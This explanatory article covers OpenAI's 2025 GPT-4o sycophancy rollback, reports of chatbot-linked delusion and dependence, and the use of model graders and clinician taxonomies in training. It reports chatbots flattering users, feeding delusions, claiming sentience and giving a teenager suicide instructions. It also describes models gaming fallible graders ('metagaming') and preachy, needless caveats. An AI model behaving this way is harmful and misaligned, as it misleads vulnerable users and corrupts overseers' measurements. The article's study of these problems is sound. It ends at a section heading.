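# How AI developers used model graders and clinicians to train and test chatbots for user wellbeing after the 2025 sycophancy episode

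## The 2025 sycophancy episode and the reports of harm

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week. OpenAI conceded that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them, through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of the truth or their own interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode adds that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its replies, so that the replies appear to improve when they haven't.

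Over the next eighteen months, OpenAI and other developers said they were tackling the problem with language models that grade chatbot replies, criteria written by clinicians, and expert panels. They were responding both to the failed update and to press accounts during 2025 of people who, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, had lost touch with reality or come to depend on it. The two are related, but the withdrawn update cannot explain most of those accounts because the dates do not match.

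### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

A language model is first trained to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of the company's two explanations of the episode, describes how post-training works for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely.

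The score a response receives in this process is a reward signal. OpenAI uses several at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal helps determine how the final model behaves.

A simple program can score some of these qualities, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, but it cannot tell whether a reply to a lonely person was kind or merely ingratiating. Clinicians can judge that, but they cannot read millions of replies. Developers therefore use model graders, which are language models that score a reply or a whole conversation against written instructions. During training, the score can serve as a reward signal that changes the chatbot. In a test, the score only measures how a finished chatbot behaves, and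 somebody still has to act on the result. OpenAI's May 2025 account names the aims of its reward signals but does not identify which signals came from model graders.

OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations test its mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed sets of material, away from live users. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which they call a "vibe check". In early 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, but those that could do so dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident invention) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. The most powerful models also undergo tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks, and adversarial testing by people inside and outside the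 company.

The last step is an A/B test. The company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test is good at finding out what people like, so it tends to miss a fault that people like, even if they like it only for the first few days.

### From rollout to rollback

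OpenAI had already made several major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the update was developed. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure for the product team.

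The offline evaluations also looked good, but in the hands-on "vibe check" some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off", in OpenAI's words. How clear that warning was remains in dispute. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy.

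No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged it and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, its term for attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but had not made this work part of the release process. Testers therefore had no measurements to support their doubts. OpenAI weighed those doubts against favorable metrics and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

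The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That Friday's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users found the changes obvious. When one asked, mockingly, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Another proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, and ChatGPT called the plan "genius" in a reply that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

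On Sunday 27 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation. It replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one that asked for warmth with honesty and ruled out sycophantic flattery, as a comparison of the two texts in Willison (2025) shows. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the fault. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company prepared to withdraw the model itself. It began the withdrawal on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

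In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison found this explanation relatively thin. OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more candid. The company disclosed that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Willison compared this explanation to a good engineering postmortem and pointed out what seems to be the central failure, that OpenAI had followed automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of its own testers.

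OpenAI said it replaced HH with an earlier version that had "more balanced" behavior. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was the late March update, known internally as GG, which was also covered by Altman's remark about the last couple of updates. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore replaced the most sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one, which hundreds of millions of people then used.

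### What OpenAI promised

In its explanation of 29 April, OpenAI made fairly general commitments to give long-term satisfaction more weight than momentary approval, let more users try a model before release, and offer a choice of personalities. Its list of 2 May was more specific. The first and most important commitment was to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have blocked its launch.

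The company also undertook to:

- build sycophancy tests into the release process;
- add, in some cases, an early "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure better how far models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

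Outsiders can easily check only the last of these, since a launch that OpenAI blocks for behavioral reasons may leave no public trace. The record in the release notes is mixed. The notes for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice included a section on known limitations, which mentioned odd variations in tone and unintended sounds. The entries for several later changes to conversational style, including the GPT-5.2 Instant update of February 2026 and the two GPT-5.3 Instant updates of March 2026, describe improvements and list no limitations.

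### Accounts of delusion and dependence

The first signs reached OpenAI in March 2025, before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

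Journalists soon reported individual cases. In early May, Rolling Stone wrote about a teacher whose partner of seven years had come to treat ChatGPT as a trusted companion within four or five weeks. The partner wept over messages that called him a "spiral starchild", according to FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025). In June, The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used the chatbot for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. Torres said that what followed distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him, according to The Star's reprint of the article, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). He had no history of mental illness that might explain it, according to the excerpt in Longreads (2025).

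Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions about his dog and his weight. In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. According to a report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2026), the conversation grew into a supposed mathematical discovery, and the chatbot advised him to warn national security agencies. Brooks later found others with similar experiences, and a support group formed. Another ChatGPT user, a 54-year-old writer named Micky Small, went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never appeared. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents her as one of several users who describe delusions that the chatbot fed.

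Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. The Times reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, at the end, supplied instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had counted nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

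Few of these cases began during the roughly five days that HH, the update OpenAI withdrew, was live. Raine's conversations about suicide began a month before the update, and the teacher's partner must have begun to decline by early April. The cases of Torres and Brooks began in May, after the rollback. If sycophancy played a part in these cases, it was the milder, longer-lasting sycophancy of the versions before and after HH.

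### How far the evidence reaches

Each of these accounts shows that a crisis coincided with a long chatbot conversation, and in many, saved messages also show that the chatbot encouraged false beliefs. No transcript can establish whether the person would have fallen ill anyway.

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of a psychiatric episode, much as one of his patients takes many showers when a manic episode begins. Alternatively, a chatbot may worsen or hasten an episode in someone who was already going to have one. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but he does not rule it out. He prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis" because it leaves the cause open. Such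 vulnerability may not be especially rare, since studies cited by the Times suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the conversations themselves. The researchers obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all, and developed 28 codes for what a message might contain. A model grader, a version of Google's Gemini, read one message at a time, together with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A message needed a score of seven to match most codes and nine to match those concerning harm. The researchers compared the grader's results with their own coding of 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the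 grader agreed with the humans at 0.566, and the humans agreed with one another at 0.613.

More than 80% of the chatbot messages carried markers of sycophancy. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in about a fifth of its messages, and all 19 participants received messages that overstated its sentience or abilities. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The study had no comparison group of untroubled users, so it can't show how unusual the 80% figure is. The participants had volunteered because they felt harmed, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories, so the study and the press accounts partly describe the same people. Moore and colleagues say that their work shows correlations. They also urge caution about any percentage that rests on a model grader, and their own results support that caution. The grader and humans agreed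 at only 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarizes a study in which clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked with chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely set off new ones. Yet 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that the danger is greatest for people who are just becoming ill and looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

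The researchers noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the period after the release makes up more than half of the study, and ChatGPT's audience grew during it, from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million later that year. More users would have brought more cases even if the model had not changed, which weakens the evidence against it. The study also covers a single hospital system and relies on a rating scale that nobody has validated clinically. Patients' records would mention a chatbot only if somebody thought to ask about it.

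The low numbers match the experience of John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital. After reading the news stories, he expected a wave of patients but never saw one, he told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Individual cases suggest different roles for chatbots. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who became psychotic during a period of chatbot use, but it too leaves the cause open. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports a London case in which drugs had triggered the mania, and the chatbot appeared to support the patient's delusions and contradict medical advice. In August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles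 on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

There is somewhat more evidence on dependence, but cause and effect are just as hard to separate. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have isolated them, or they may have used the chatbot more because they were already isolated.

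On current evidence, sycophantic replies probably made some people's delusions worse, but they have not been shown to cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. A chatbot that confirms a frightened person's delusion has failed that person either way, so the distinction has limited bearing on what developers should do. It matters a great deal for any claim about how many people chatbots have harmed or how many a safer model has protected.

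### OpenAI's later steps in 2025

- **4 August.** In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) the company admitted that GPT-4o had at times "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It introduced reminders to take a break and said that more than 90 physicians had helped it build rubrics, lists of criteria for grading replies.
- **August.** GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. On 26 August, in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.
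- **2 September.** OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) laid out a 120-day plan: a council of experts, a larger role for the company's network of physicians, parental controls, and the transfer of some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer.
- **3 October.** OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of the model, to recognize distress better and calm such conversations.
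- **14 October.** The company named the members of its council in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). There were eight at the time, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*.
- **27 October.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gave the first detailed results for the 3 October update, on which more than 170 clinicians had worked. The company said that it would from then on test every new model for emotional reliance, and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, before release.

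## Scoring sycophancy and using the score as a training reward

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. Developers combine such a reward with others, some of which may favor flattery, so the result depends on how heavily they weight each one.

### How one reward can outweigh another

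Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply, so a developer with several reward signals has to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. OpenAI has not published its weights or its formula, so the figures in the following example are invented.

A user asks ChatGPT for its opinion of a weak business plan, and the model writes two replies, one candid and one flattering. The main signal, which covers accuracy, helpfulness and safety, favors the candid reply, but the thumbs signal, which reflects whether users are likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, favors the flattering one.

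| Invented example | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the main signal alone, the candid reply scores 0.8 and the flattering reply scores 0.5. The candid reply still scores higher when the thumbs signal carries 30% of the weight. At 40%, the candid reply's total is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.64, while the flattering reply's is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.66. The totals are equal at 37.5%. Above that weight, training makes flattery more likely, even though the main signal's scores for both replies haven't changed.

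The thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April 2025 appears to have helped tip the balance in this way. OpenAI said each change in that update had looked beneficial by itself, as one would expect if no single change reached the tipping point. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the teams investigating the failure found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The weights may not explain everything, since OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

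A developer could drop the thumbs signal, but a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and other graders may miss the fault. Another option, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to add a signal that directly penalizes flattery.

### The sycophancy score in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, says that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's replies less than post-training does. OpenAI therefore changed GPT-5's training. It scored how sycophantic the model's replies were in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, and this score "was used as a reward signal in training". Less sycophantic replies presumably earned more reward.

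OpenAI then tested the result in two ways. The offline evaluation used messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145. In GPT-5, the fast model that answers most questions, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. The fast model's score was 64% below GPT-4o's, which OpenAI described as "nearly 3x better".

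The other test, an online measurement, estimated how often sycophancy occurred in real traffic. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. It called these figures preliminary. The baseline was the GPT-4o in use at the time, not the version withdrawn in April, which would have made the reduction look larger.

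Sycophancy fell on all these measures, and the online result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on hand-picked conversations. But OpenAI left out most of the information needed to interpret the figures. It did not define the scale, so 0.145 could be the share of sycophantic replies or an average severity. It also gave no starting rate for the online measurement. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 10%, but more than 12% if it had been 40%.

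OpenAI also did not identify the grader, publish its instructions, or report how often it agreed with people. It did not specify that a language model assigned the scores in training, although the number of replies involved makes that likely. In the same document, OpenAI gave much more detail about how it graded hallucination. It had people check a model grader's verdicts on factual claims and reported 75% agreement. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. For some other factual tests, OpenAI named its o3 model as the grader and published the exact instructions. Sycophancy is harder to define than factual error, so a check against human judgment would have been more useful for sycophancy.

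OpenAI also did not disclose the weight of the sycophancy reward, which could determine whether the reward had any effect. In the invented example, the candid reply has a total of 0.64 and the flattering reply 0.66. Suppose that a grader scores them 0.1 and 0.8 for sycophancy, and that training subtracts a tenth of this score from each total. The candid reply then scores higher, by 0.63 to 0.58. With a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the flattering reply would still score higher. It would also do so at the higher weight, by 0.64 to 0.63, if the grader failed to detect most of the flattery and gave it a sycophancy score of 0.2.

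OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Without a published series of scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the August 2025 improvement lasted.

### When the same grader trains and tests a model

Every grader makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. If a grader detects lavish praise but misses quiet agreement with a false belief, training will remove the praise and may leave the agreement. The model's score will rise, partly because the model has become less sycophantic. But if the developer then tests the model with the same grader, the test will also miss any remaining agreement, and the model will score better than a careful human reader would rate it.

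OpenAI described this danger in its discussion of deception in GPT-5, writing that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning because a successful attempt earns a high reward. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, since training reinforces any habit that raises the score, whether or not it improves the reply.

Testing should use new conversations, to show whether a model has learned more than how to handle its training examples, and a different grader or a panel of people, to show whether it has learned more than how to satisfy one grader. OpenAI did not say that it had kept either separate from training for sycophancy. It described both the training conversations and the offline test messages as resembling real traffic, and did not mention whether they overlapped. The online measurement did use new conversations, which makes it the stronger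 of the two results, but if the training grader also scored those conversations, it would miss the same kinds of sycophancy that it missed in training.

OpenAI has been more explicit about such separation elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Half of them came from an attacking model that had not generated any training data. A few days after publication, OpenAI revised the document to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It also described a check for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only doing the task. These precautions mostly concern the test material and the tested model, so they would not reveal a fault in the grader.

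The published figures may overstate GPT-5's gains, but that doesn't mean the gains were false. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the model as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking, and users noticed a change too, soon complaining that it was cold.

### What is known about emotional reliance

OpenAI has made no equally direct statement about emotional reliance. When it released GPT-5, it said that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. It was still asking clinicians and researchers for feedback on its definitions and tests. It hoped to develop reliable benchmarks that could "in turn be used to make our models safer". That could mean using the benchmarks as training rewards or only to show staff where a model needed work.

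By October 2025 OpenAI had written taxonomies, detailed guides that describe types of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired replies to them. OpenAI wrote that these guides "help us teach the model" and also help track its performance, and that it post-trains the model to reduce unsafe replies. So the taxonomies had some role in training, but OpenAI did not say how it used them. Staff could have used them to select or write ideal replies for the model to imitate, or turned them into instructions for a grader and used the resulting score as a reward. The accompanying addendum to the system card describes model graders only as a way to evaluate finished models.

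The documents of 2026 go a little further:

- **5 May.** OpenAI described tests in which a language model plays a distressed or dependent user over many turns. It wrote in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that these simulations had "enabled continued improvements", without explaining how.
- **14 May.** In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company said that it had worked with mental health experts to update its policies and training. This work covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.
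- **3 September.** OpenAI said that improvements to GPT-6 Astra's alignment included "our grading during reinforcement learning". It had also built new protections for users under 18 into post-training, with emotional reliance among the subjects covered. The model learned not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, according to the GPT-6 Astra card.

The September document comes closest to an answer, since it confirms that OpenAI trained a model directly on emotional reliance, at least for teenagers. But the remark about grading is in a separate passage on alignment in general, and OpenAI did not connect the two. It would be unsurprising if the company rewarded low scores for emotional reliance as it had for sycophancy, but the public record does not establish that it did.

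### The pull of user preference

When GPT-5 reached ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o and other older models disappeared without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had relied on the older models for work, and others felt a personal loss. One user wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

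By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and he called removing GPT-4o suddenly a mistake. GPT-4o returned for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

On 15 August OpenAI also announced a "warmer and friendlier" version of GPT-5 that would use small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". The company said that these were not flattery and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In tests of emotional reliance that OpenAI built later, the 15 August version broke the company's policy in about half of a set of deliberately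 difficult conversations. A model can evidently do well on a test of sycophancy and still encourage dependence.

In September OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to other models, as planned, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison reproduced. Turley said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

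In October, as commercial pressure grew, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Making the chatbot more ingratiating might help staff reach that target, but they had just trained it to be less so.

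OpenAI released its next model on 12 November and described it as "warmer by default". In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company said users had made clear that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to", and it added more personalities for users to choose from. In one of its examples, a user asked for relaxation tips. GPT-5 went almost straight to a list, whereas GPT-5.1 Instant began with "I've got you, Ron" and added that stress was normal with everything going on lately.

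OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant also did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on emotional reliance, both offline and in live traffic, though the live-traffic result had low statistical confidence. It still did better than the version of 15 August. OpenAI did not attribute the decline to the warmer tone, and a single small change cannot show that warmth was the cause. One outside commentary, *GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes*, criticized the model in its title, where "glazes" is slang for "flatters". Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained that OpenAI offered "vanishingly little detail" about what its internal benchmarks tested.

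In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users that could mean several hundred thousand people. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI did not say whether its staff had used that feedback to guide their own judgment or as a training reward, which is the distinction that mattered in April 2025.

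Some users protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate the model themselves. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI had scheduled the chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest, for removal from its developer platform on 16 February (VentureBeat, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*). OpenAI also removed the warmer GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, four months after its release (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

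By then users had a different complaint, that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy. OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model's tone could feel "cringe" and that it made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. The new model, released on 3 March, was supposed to drop phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." So users do not always want more emotional language, and reassurance they did not ask for can annoy them as much as coldness does.

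OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring the user that they were "not broken". GPT-5.3 Instant left this out, and OpenAI presented its reply as the better one. But the new reply still flattered the user in a subtler way, suggesting that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and telling the user that they tend to want authenticity and depth. The announcement includes measurements of hallucination but none of this change in style.

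OpenAI later tested for preachiness. It reported in the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026 that the model was less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats.

### Did the newer models lose empathy?

Many people who protested GPT-4o's retirement said its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5.

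A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The scenarios included a recent bereavement, a romantic attachment to the chatbot and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. Each consisted of ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the chatbot answered. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A model grader read each reply together with the conversation up to that point and scored it from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

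| Average score in Keeman and Keeman | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Respect for boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores across several groups. For empathy, it gave H = 4.33 and a p-value of 0.115, meaning that differences at least this large would occur 11.5% of the time if the models were alike. This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it does not count as evidence of a difference. The newer models were clearly better at recognizing a crisis, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

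The averages don't show how low the scores fell in individual turns. In the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a scenario where a lonely retired person came to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 in the first turn to 4 in the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at 9.87. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5-mini when a user with panic attacks sought advice, scoring 9.68 for advice safety against 7.64.

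To explain why people missed GPT-4o's empathy if empathy was unchanged, Keeman and Keeman suggest that the model was less predictable and that users remembered its best moments. Their data support this only weakly. The standard deviation of the empathy scores, a measure of their spread, was only slightly higher for GPT-4o (0.73) than for GPT-5-mini (0.63). The spread was larger still for o4-mini, which users didn't become as attached to, perhaps because fewer people talked to it. A simpler explanation is that users were calling something else empathy. The researchers cite earlier work in which people rated GPT-4's replies about 31% more empathetic than human ones, although the replies relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. Someone used to such replies could well feel that a less flattering model had stopped caring.

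Nearly all the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room to register differences, so the study does not show that the models were equally empathetic. The choice of models is a larger problem. The researchers describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but at launch OpenAI said the mini versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. Most people who complained about GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 were therefore probably talking about another model. The test also ran outside ChatGPT with the researchers' own system prompt, and the user's messages were scripted, so a flattering reply could not influence what the user said next.

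The scores come from EmpathyC, a commercial product made by a company that the first author founded. Its criteria draw on established ideas about psychotherapy, but Keeman and Keeman had not yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings.

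## How clinicians' judgments become grading criteria

Developers can write clinicians' judgments into a model grader's instructions, or treat those judgments as correct answers and measure how often the grader matches them. During 2025, OpenAI gathered material suited to both uses from more than 170 clinicians. It has published more about who the clinicians were than about how it used their answers.

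### The taxonomies

OpenAI describes a five-step process. Staff map the types of harm that might occur, then start to measure them with test conversations, real traffic and user research. They review their definitions and policies with outside specialists in mental health and safety. They then post-train the model and change the product to reduce unsafe replies, and measure again. Because the specialists join after OpenAI has mapped the harms and drafted its definitions, they can probably correct a definition more easily than they can point out a kind of harm the company never considered.

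OpenAI developed its taxonomies, which are guides to sensitive conversations, through this work. The mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies with intense symptoms. It left the most acute depression to its existing work on suicide and self-harm. The clinicians it consulted endorsed these priorities.

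The emotional reliance taxonomy separates "healthy engagement" from worrying patterns of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model. Frequent or affectionate use does not seem to count as worrying by itself, so long as the rest of the person's life doesn't suffer. But OpenAI has not described healthy engagement in detail or published the full guide, so outsiders can't tell how a grader should treat a widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening and still sees his children on Sundays.

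OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The chatbot thanks the user, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and adds that the user deserves connection with others too. OpenAI evidently wants warmth combined with a nudge toward other people. Yet the chatbot also offers to be there at any time and closes by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. Clinicians might disagree about whether that question is a good way to explore why the user avoids people or an invitation to keep talking to the chatbot.

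Clinicians could also disagree about the sample reply on delusions. The user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The chatbot gently denies this, offers breathing and grounding exercises, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. It also explains the experience as something that can happen when people are anxious or overwhelmed. The belief that an outside force is inserting thoughts is a classic symptom of psychosis, so a psychiatrist could reasonably want a reply that talks less about stress and urges medical help more strongly. OpenAI presents the reply as a good one, so a grader built on its taxonomy would presumably have to score it as good.

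### What OpenAI asked of the clinicians

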